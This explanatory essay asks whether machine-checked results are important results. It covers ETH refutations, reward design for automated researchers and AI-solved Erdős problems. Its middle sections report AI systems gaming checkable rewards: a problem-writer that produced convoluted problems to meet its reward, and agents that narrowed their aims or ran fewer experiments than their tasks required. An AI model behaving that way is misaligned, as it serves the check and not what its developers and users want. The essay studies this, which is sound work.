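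One example is the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n, and SH still rules out an exponent of n^0.99. For a million points, n^0.99 is about 871,000, so the exponent changes little. The translation from 3-SAT was the important part of the old proof, and researchers can use it with the new assumption.

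Another problem loses more of its lower bound if SH is assumed instead of ETH. In this problem, k² people are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to find a clique with one person from each row. Trying every choice takes about k^k steps, and under ETH no algorithm could improve much on that exponent. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes about 2^k steps. For k = 1,000, k^k is 10^3000 and 2^k is about 10^301. Brunner and colleagues note that one researcher has proposed a separate hypothesis just to keep the old bound for this problem.

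Some results gained importance. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), a paper on simple kinds of circuits, argues that the refutations "underline the importance" of lower bounds that need no hypothesis. A lower bound is a proof that a problem takes at least a certain amount of work. SH, by then 36 years old, became useful again because a more popular assumption had failed.

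A theorem's significance can change after it is proved, as happened with theorems about the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A fairly simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers conjectured that no algorithm could beat that by a fixed power of n. They had also proved that either 3SUM and 15 to 20 other problems all have such an algorithm or none of them does. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic then produced an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The equivalences had been evidence that all these problems were hard, and now they provide faster algorithms for all of them.

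### Kempe's flawed proof

A proof can also be important even if it fails a check. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for eleven years.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a region, coloured the remaining, smaller map with four colours, and tried to put the region back. This is easy if the region's neighbours use at most three colours. For a region with four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, Kempe started from the red neighbour and marked every region that can be reached by stepping only on red and blue.

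If this chain does not reach the blue neighbour, Kempe could swap red and blue along it. The red neighbour then turns blue, which leaves red free for the missing region. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Kempe could then swap green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour, which leaves green free.

For a region with five neighbours, Kempe sometimes had to make two swaps. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which each swap works alone but the two together give adjacent regions the same colour. A proof assistant would have rejected Kempe's 1879 proof. But Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken developed the same approach in their computer proof of 1976.

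Kempe's argument for four neighbours is valid, so a checker could have certified that part separately, but the verdict on the whole proof would still have been a bad guide to the value of its ideas. In Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says that some of his theorems about the time and memory that computations need came out of a failed attempt to prove something else.

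### Does a proof inherit the importance of its question?

Mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the primes are distributed, one of their most important problems long before it was proved in 2026. Once they knew the proof was correct, they had little need to judge its importance separately. For a question like that, a correct proof and a prior ranking seem to be enough to show that the result matters.

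Problems are often ranked by importance before they are solved, and prizes for famous problems depend on this. But people do the ranking, and checking a solution shows only that it is correct. A problem's rank can also change because another problem is solved, even though the problem itself stays the same. P versus NP asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that it became the biggest open problem in mathematics when the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

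An answer may also matter less than the question led people to expect. The new 3SUM algorithm refutes the conjecture, but for a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992. Gasarch still expects that nobody can do much better than n², and suggests conjecturing that n^1.5 is the limit. The original conjecture stood in for the vaguer question of whether large improvements were possible, and the refutation leaves that question mostly open.

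People may also want to understand the answer, as they did with the four-colour theorem. Fortnow asks whether anyone would be satisfied by a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. In any case, a prior ranking helps only with questions that somebody has already asked, not with a new definition or a theorem that nobody thought to look for.

### Giving the checker more to read

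Developers could give a checker more than a proof to read, including the published literature, a list of people's aims, and a record of which results researchers use. The four-step argument does not rule out such a program, because its input would include the result's surroundings.

Such a checker would no longer be checking correctness, however, and its verdicts would hold only as of a given date. Its inputs would also need support that it could not provide. In the earlier example, a perfect safety test was worth 9 to a developer deciding whether to deploy an AI system. A proof assistant could verify that calculation, but not that the system had a 0.9 probability of being safe or that a failure would cost 100. It could certify only that the test is worth 9 if those probabilities and stakes are right. Someone would still have to defend those assumptions, as with the theorems that assumed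 ETH. Programs that score how interesting a conjecture is have the same limitation, though they may still be useful.

A more promising suggestion is to compute importance from the structure of mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) represent mathematics as a network of statements linked by deductions. They suggest measuring how much a theorem compresses the network, which is subtler than counting the results that depend on it. Suppose 200 proofs all need the same 50 lines of argument. Stating those lines once as a theorem and citing it in each proof saves 199 × 50 = 9,950 lines, apart from the citations.

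Such measures are repeatable and reflect something mathematicians value. They fit Hardy's idea that serious theorems connect with many others. But a plain count of the results that depend on a theorem is easy to inflate. A program could derive a million sums from n + (n + 1) = 2n + 1, which would give the formula a million dependent results. Compression is harder to inflate this way, because each sum already has a very short proof. But a library full of long, pointless proofs would still make their shared steps look valuable.

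The measure also depends on which network it uses. A library such as mathlib contains what people have chosen to put there, so a theorem's score changes as they add more. The network of everything provable would not depend on anyone's choices, but Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as infinite and computationally intractable. Even just joining statements in pairs with "and" turns 10 statements into roughly 100 after one round, 10,000 after two, and 100 million after three.

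ETH raises a further problem for this proposal. The hypothesis was false all along, so the network of provable statements was the same on 25 October as on 27 October. Any measure computed from that network alone would give each conditional theorem the same score on both days. A count of published theorems that assume ETH would hardly have changed either. Only people's knowledge had changed, and with it their reasons for caring about those theorems. Barkeshli and colleagues do not claim that structure is enough to decide what matters, and they want independent tests of any system that picks out discoveries, including human evaluation.

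### Waiting to see what people use

Perhaps importance can be confirmed later, as a replication confirms an experiment. If many researchers build on a theorem, that is good evidence that it matters to them, and better evidence than a prediction made at publication.

The comparison with replication is imperfect. A failed replication changes scientists' minds about a fact that stayed the same, but when researchers stop using a theorem, its importance may itself have changed. Researchers had used ETH for 27 years before it was refuted, and Brunner and colleagues put the number of lower bounds based on it in the hundreds, if not thousands. A historian writing in 2025 would have been right to call those bounds important to the field at the time, even though the refutation changed which of them were worth teaching in 2027. Evidence from use can also arrive very late, since researchers have ignored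 some papers for decades before recognising their value.

A defender could define importance as the total of everything a result ever contributes. That total would not change from year to year, but it would still depend on facts outside the proof. The clique theorem would have contributed more if nobody had found the new algorithm, yet its statement and proof would have been the same, so a certificate could not show which total was correct. The total would also be of little use to someone choosing what to read this week.

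### Is importance only an opinion?

Even if importance depends on what people want, the way researchers argued about ETH suggests that judgments of importance can be right or wrong. If importance were only a matter of opinion, a certificate still could not contain it.

After the refutation, *WIRED* ran a headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues disagreed, and supported their view by proving which bounds survive under SH and how much weaker each becomes. Their theorems show that anyone who cared about the old bound for three-colouring still has nearly all of it, which is a good reason to think the headline was exaggerated. But the theorems do not settle how much anyone should care about the difference between n and n^0.99.

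People's aims differ, but whether a result serves a given aim is often a matter of fact. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. Even for the better version, the puzzle must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has fewer than 2^300 atoms. An engineer who wants to solve puzzles faster can therefore ignore the algorithm, at least in its present form, but it matters to a theorist who wants to know whether exponential growth is unavoidable. They can agree on every fact about the algorithm and still rank it differently, each for reasons the other understands.

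People can sometimes know whether a result matters. Complexity theorists could tell at once that a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was important, because they know how many theorems assume it. Anyone can tell that the sum of two random 40-digit numbers almost certainly doesn't matter. An assayer's certificate that a bar is pure gold doesn't give its price, but a dealer can find the price by looking at the market. Similarly, checking that a result is correct doesn't show its importance, but people can argue that it matters, predict whether it will, and revise their judgement as circumstances change.

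## What does a researcher rewarded for checkable results choose to work on?

If a researcher is rewarded for results that pass a check, regardless of their importance, and can choose the questions, the researcher has a reason to look for whatever passes with the least effort. Economists studied the same problem in human employees long before anyone built an automated researcher.

### The teacher's bonus

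Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute of the time about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests.

In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides time between a task whose results the employer can measure and one whose results nobody can measure. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured output. Both tasks are equally tiring, so moving an hour from one to the other takes no extra effort. The employee also enjoys working up to a point, and so would do some work without the bonus.

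Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week. On a fixed salary, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and can follow the school's wishes, say 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on everything else, including encouraging curiosity. If the school then adds even a small bonus for test scores, only hours spent on basic skills earn extra money. The teacher moves all 40 hours to basic skills and perhaps works a 41st, leaving no time to encourage curiosity even if total effort rises.

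Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of the other task.

The result is so extreme because effort moves freely between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other. If teaching spelling made it easier to teach writing, a bonus for spelling could improve both. Likewise, rewarding checkable results might not harm important research if small results make large ones easier to reach.

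*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. A developer cares about many qualities of a system's output but evaluates only some of them. Wang and Huang assume that the system behaves as if it gave a weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what the developer wants. They prove that the system will then tend to put too little effort into the qualities that nobody evaluates. Most of this result follows from the assumption that λ is above 0. The theorem does not give the size of the shortfall, and the developer might never notice it if λ were tiny.

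### Two kinds of question

The error can be large when nobody evaluates importance. For example, suppose a researcher has 1,000 units of computing time and can work on either peripheral or central questions.

| | Peripheral questions | Central questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt passes the check | 60% | 5% |
| Value of a result that passes | 1 | 100 |
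| Attempts with 1,000 units | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected number of results | 600 | 10 |
| Expected total value | 600 | 1,000 |
| Expected results per unit | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The central questions are the better use of the budget. But a researcher who gets a reward of 1 for each result that passes verification will choose the peripheral questions, because their expected reward per unit of budget is 60 times higher (0.6 compared with 0.01).

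These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect a gap in pass rates. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, found that AI systems did best on structured tasks with outside checks, and much worse on tasks that needed novelty or scientific judgement.

A stricter check does not change the choice if it lowers the pass rates for both kinds of question by the same proportion. Halving both rates reduces the rewards per unit to 0.3 and 0.005, which still differ by a factor of 60.

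A better researcher would not solve the problem either. Suppose every attempt at both kinds of question succeeded. Peripheral questions would bring a reward of 1 per unit of budget and central questions only 0.2, because each central question uses five times as much of the budget. The researcher would still choose the peripheral questions and produce results worth 1,000, when the same budget could have produced results worth 20,000. This loss is far larger than the less able researcher's.

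A developer might multiply the reward by a rating of importance. To change the researcher's choice, central results would need ratings more than 60 times as high as peripheral ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reward would be at least 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for peripheral results and at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for central ones. A scale from 1 to 100 would be wide enough, since central results could then reach 0.01 × 100 = 1. But if a rater gave peripheral results a 2 instead of a 1, their reward would rise to 1.2, again higher than the reward for central results. Ratings therefore have to be accurate at the bottom of the scale as well as the top, whether people or AI models supply them.

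Wang and Huang's mixture can be used to estimate how much a researcher must care about importance to choose central questions. If the researcher gives a weight λ to passing and 1 − λ to true value, a unit spent on peripheral questions is worth 0.6 for any λ. A unit spent on central questions is worth 0.01λ + (1 − λ), which is greater than 0.6 only when λ is below about 0.4. A researcher who cared somewhat more about importance than about passing would therefore choose central questions, so the reward need not be perfect.

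Developers can limit the choice by supplying a list of questions, such as the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. A researcher could still start with the easiest ones, but a fixed list eventually runs out of them. A system that writes its own questions could keep producing easy ones forever, such as simple sums.

### When AI systems set the problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a system of this kind. One copy of a language model wrote mathematical problems in Lean, and a second copy tried to prove them. The problem-writer got no reward for a problem that the solver never proved, or for one among the easiest 30%. Among the rest, harder problems earned more. The researchers wanted these problems to give the solver useful practice for 3,323 target problems.

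When the problem-writer was rewarded only for problems that were hard but solvable, it learned to produce long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or". These problems met the reward's criteria but did little to help the solver with its targets.

Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a third copy of the model score each problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target. They multiplied the two rewards, and the problems stayed simple and related to their targets. After 200 rounds, the solver could prove more of the targets than a model almost a hundred times its size could with four attempts at each.

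So a rating can work, even when a fairly small model supplies it. But this rating measured relevance to targets people had already chosen, which is much easier to judge than the importance of a new question. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the scoring instructions after reading the problems and finding their flaws.

Agents that choose whole studies have been less impressive. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose their own question about societal problems that they could study with open data. In each of five runs, an agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, chose one, carried out the study and wrote a paper, with no research advice from people.

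The agents chose what to work on by adding up their own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. This total did not include how well a study could be verified, but verification mattered earlier. Their instructions required them to revise or discard any question that depended on AI judgements they could not compare with public data. They also had to drop questions that needed technology they could not use.

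An AI reviewer reran each study and gave all five drafts 5 out of 5 for verifiability, but 2 or 3 for novelty and 2 for generality. Two other AI models, which read only the final papers, also gave low scores for both. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

Four of the five studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images. In the last run, the question with the second-highest score was whether software for separating sounds would preserve faint bird calls. The agent dropped that question because it could not get the software. It then studied whether the satellite data helped match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding, and could not establish that they did.

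The agents were trying to choose novel questions, so their low novelty scores suggest that the data and technology requirements largely determined what they chose. But Fujimura did not run the system without those requirements, so the cause could be something else, such as the model's poor taste. Five runs with one research model are also a small sample, and no person graded the papers. The perfect verifiability scores are partly due to instructions that made the agents keep records for the reviewer to rerun. Nobody trained the agents on their results, so the study is about screening questions for checkability rather than rewarding it.

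*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent whose default goal is to find an open problem where the best known answer is an object or number that a program can check exactly. In three runs, it chose one problem about sorting and two about error-correcting codes. It matched the published record on all three, for less than $10 each. These choices were reasonable given the goal, which doesn't require the problem to matter.

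Agents may also narrow a question that people have chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money. The papers' original authors rejected both results and gave each 2 out of 4 for significance. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of nine agents on open scientific problems, reports that agents did less than the tasks required by running fewer experiments, making easier comparisons or narrowing their aims.

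Training on checkable tasks could produce these habits, but so could a lack of skill or a poor sense of what is publishable. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, but they do show that an agent given an important question may not attempt it.

### Stricter checks and better discoveries

Many builders of research systems respond to poor results by adding checks. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran an experiment to test whether this helps. They fixed their hypothesis and main analysis before collecting the data.

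Chen and colleagues had a language model propose 20 rules at a time for one of two tasks, either ordering jobs in a factory or deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside units. They filtered the same 20 rules with each of three increasingly strict checks. For each check, they took the passing rule that did best on training data and scored it once on held-out data. They did the same with 20 random rules, and repeated the comparison 100 times for each task. They expected the model's lead over the random rules to grow as the check became stricter.

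The lead did not consistently grow as the checks became stricter. In the factory task, it was 0.28 with the weakest and middle checks and 0.38 with the strictest, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the vehicle task, it fell from 0.10 to 0.06. The weakest and middle checks selected the same rule in 199 of 200 cases. In one vehicle session, the strictest check rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the held-out data, and its replacement scored 0.

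A check can only select from what a researcher has proposed. In nearly half the cases, the best random rule beat the model's best rule on the training data, so the model had missed good rules that no check could recover. Adding the random rules to the model's proposals improved the factory results by 1.52 but did not improve the vehicle results. Chen and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data and plan to test it properly.

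The experiment is a weak guide to current research systems. The model had only half a billion parameters, and both tasks were narrow. In the vehicle task, the strictest check caught only four more of 310 specially made test rules than the weakest did, so the experiment barely varied strictness in that task. The factory result does not rule out a modest benefit from stricter checking. The experiment also defined "discovery quality" as performance on held-out data, so it did not measure importance. It is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a stricter check will improve what a researcher proposes. In the example of the two kinds of question, halving both pass rates likewise did not change the researcher's choice.

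### AI and the narrowing of science

Scientists have used AI for decades, mostly in forms much simpler than today's agents, and their papers offer evidence on a larger scale. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000.

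To measure the range of topics, they used software that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space based on its title and abstract, with papers on similar subjects close together. They took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's work.

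The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and became research leaders 1.37 years sooner. A choice that benefits each scientist may therefore narrow the field as a whole.

Hao and colleagues studied why AI work goes to some topics rather than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers preferred questions they could check, because plentiful data make it easier to train a system and test it on held-out examples. But the study did not test that explanation, and abundant data could attract researchers for other reasons.

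Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% narrowing of the range is also modest, and it can be an improvement if the neglected topics were poor ones. The people in this study chose their own topics, so it gives only indirect evidence about what an automated researcher would choose.

AI has broadened research in at least one field. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow experiments. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no known structure then rose by 15 to 40%, relative to proteins whose structure was already known. They have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research fits the idea that researchers choose topics where data are available, because AlphaFold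 supplied data about proteins they had neglected.

### Human careers reward counting too

Human scientists are also rewarded for things that are easier to count than importance. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that rewarding scientists for publishing many papers can change research even if few of them deliberately adapt to it. Laboratories whose habits produce more papers place more of their students in jobs, and the students take those habits with them. Rewarding a system for verifiable results can change its research in a similar way, even if the system isn't trying to pass the check.

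*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a related simulation to compare cautious laboratories with ones that take large risks. Risky laboratories can thrive, because the few that succeed earn so much credit that they train much of the next generation. But if their success is hard to pass on to students, cautious laboratories tend to take over.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied links between chemicals in 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. About 86% of the links reported had already appeared in earlier papers. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers that introduced a new chemical.

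A scientist who wanted only citations should therefore try for a new link only if the project was at least 76% (8.38/11.00) as likely to succeed as a repeat. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues could not observe failed projects, but they thought risky work was unlikely to succeed that often, so repeating known links was probably the better way to collect citations.

Yet scientists took more risks than this calculation justifies. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists do so in the hope of exceptional recognition, since the winners of 137 scientific prizes had reported new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists. A major prize can be worth far more to a scientist than a long list of ordinary papers, and a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't allow for such large differences in reward. Curiosity also motivates many scientists. An automated researcher has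 similar motives only if its developers managed to train them into it.

### What small results are good for

A preference for small results is sometimes correct. In the example, peripheral work produced 60% of the value of central work, and if a central result were worth less than 60 instead of 100, peripheral work would be the better choice. Peripheral work is also safer for anyone with a small budget. With 50 units, a researcher could make only ten attempts at central questions and would have about a 60% chance of ending with nothing, while the same budget would produce about 30 peripheral results.

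Routine work can also lead to something unexpected. O'Connor gives the example of Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin while doing ordinary bacteriology, after mould contaminated some old dishes. More often, O'Connor says, such work brings dependable progress in small steps.

Small results are most valuable when they make large ones easier. Suppose a researcher spends 500 units on peripheral questions and gets 300 results worth 1 each, and these supply enough methods and data to double the pass rate for central questions to 10%. The other 500 units allow 100 attempts at central questions, which produce ten results worth 100 each. The total value is 1,300, more than either kind of work could produce alone.

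But a researcher rewarded only for results that pass would never switch to central questions, because even at the higher pass rate they bring a reward of 0.02 per unit, against 0.6 for peripheral ones. For such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offering strong rewards only in the first. A laboratory could do this by rewarding automated researchers for results that pass, while people with no stake in how many pass decide what to work on and when to move to harder questions.

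## What has the wave of machine-checked mathematics shown?

Mathematics came close to this division of labour in 2025 and 2026. People had already written down the open questions, AI systems tried to answer them, and proof assistants checked many of the answers. This is the largest test so far of whether producing many verified results will yield important ones, and very few of the early results were important.

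### Forgotten problems

Many of the questions came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996, often offering cash prizes of $10 to several thousand dollars. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By August 2025 it listed nearly 1,000.

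Some of the problems Bloom had marked as open had old solutions he had not found, and AI was good at finding them. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and got a reference to a published answer. He and a colleague at OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. AI tools soon helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of literature search. These searches were useful, but they found theorems that mathematicians had already proved.

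It was also easy to mistake an old result for a new one. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a solution to what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. A proof assistant would not have caught the mistake, because it doesn't check whether a result is new. Barreto and Price succeeded with a different problem the following January.

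Google DeepMind worked through the list more systematically. In January 2026 a team reported using its Gemini model to screen 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, together about 2% of the 700. In May another DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems already written in formal logic, for a few hundred dollars each.

Even if all nine formal proofs are valid, the count of solved problems can be nine, seven or four. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 items were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems. The agent clearly resolved four of these. The answer to a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and the last two are still open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant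 of the other.

Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The systems tried every problem on a list, with no instruction to prefer peripheral ones, and those they solved were often problems that few people had seriously attempted.

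### The unit distance result

The first clear exception came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, a point in the middle has four others at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5 it has 12, because three steps in one direction and four in the other also cover a distance of 1 (3² + 4² = 5²). With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36.

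Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids, meaning that the number of pairs per point would grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Most mathematicians believed this, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample.

OpenAI published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and, separately, how much it mattered. Fields Medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what might come later.

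OpenAI published these comments alongside its own result, so some caution is reasonable. But Bloom, who had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, also calls the solution a watershed.

The reasons they gave had little to do with the proof's certainty. The problem was famous, many papers had made partial progress on it, and the answer was a surprise. The model had also used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Hardy looked for this kind of connection in a serious theorem.

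Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, applied related techniques to a version of another Erdős conjecture. This "sum-product" conjecture states, roughly, that a large set of numbers cannot have both few different pairwise sums and few different pairwise products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has only 7 sums but 9 products, counting a number paired with itself, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers where both counts grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

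### Rating a problem before anyone solves it

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff had helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, but the company credited the mathematical arguments to its system. The software developer Willison (2026) notes on a blog that there had been no progress on the main question of each problem for at least ten years, and that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

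Ten years without progress can mean that a problem is hard, or that nobody was interested. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had already tried to separate the two. In July it launched a collection of open problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Working mathematicians suggested the problems, and a board consisting of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviewed how notable they were. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

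| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical output were of this calibre, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it. |
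| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

The upper tiers depend on how widely news of a solution would spread. None of the tiers depends on how the solution is checked, so the board could assign them before any solution existed. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the more conservative one because it did not want to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

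The board members disagreed on some points. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems are there. Litt admits to not caring for some of them, and thinks that many can be judged only once people see whether a solution contains anything new.

The check also limited which problems the board could consider. A program can test a specific object, such as a number or a network, but it usually cannot confirm a general proof written in ordinary language. Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have fitted the format but a proof would not. Epoch acknowledges that this excludes very many important questions.

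Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch avoided this restriction in *FrontierMath Erdős* by asking for Lean proofs. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site, and the pair turned them into 68 formal conjectures. Each problem had to be one whose solution by a human would be worthy of a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems are about one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

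The format still leaves out work that mathematicians value. If someone showed that one of these conjectures would imply a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians would often treat that result as the definitive answer for the time being. It would earn no credit on the benchmark, because it neither proves nor disproves the conjecture.

In the first results, from September 2026, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture and $300 to spend on it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. DeepMind had reported a similar rate, 2%, in January, but it had screened hundreds of problems of every quality. Bloom had picked these 68 for being hard and interesting, so a reader could not see from the percentages alone that anything had changed.

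GPT-6 Astra resolved five after further attempts, at a total computing cost of more than $220,000. One was the first problem on Bloom's site, a 1931 question about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fractions for these two sets are 8/16 and 7/16, and the best earlier constructions had reached about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes.

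Erdős had called this perhaps his first serious problem. The official score excludes it because the solution cost $405, which was over the budget.

### The 722 manuscripts

The 3% figure soon looked out of date as a guide to what AI could do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to the public.

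At the time, Lean had checked 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to OpenAI's figure in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI had already removed three other manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised more than a dozen within two days.

The most detailed early assessment is *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis for the research group Paradigm 3. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of all the problems it was given. Leech and colleagues add that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

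To judge importance, they first compared the release with a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and found that it included 90 of them. AI models had ranked the problems, so that figure is only as reliable as the models' judgement. They then commented on individual results, treating significance, formal verification, originality, consequences for other work, and practical use separately. They relied heavily on mathematicians' public comments. Because they began with the most spectacular results, their ratings do not describe a typical manuscript.

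Their first example is a 199-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any band of fixed width within the strip. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, so the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). Lean accepted the theorem, but Leech and colleagues assess its significance, originality and practical value separately. They call its significance unprecedented if the proof is right, and four other manuscripts in the release already cite it. They are less sure about its originality, since its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. They see no practical value in it.

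Other experts were just as impressed. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one proof in the release would have meant an "instant Fields Medal" for a human. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a blog for mathematicians, Xiaolei Wu found that the release covered almost all the major open problems in group theory. Henry Wilton, who was angry about the release, named three solved problems he cared a lot about and said there were at least ten more. Wu also mentions people who insisted that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important. The contributors were volunteers writing within days, so the collection cannot show how common each view was.

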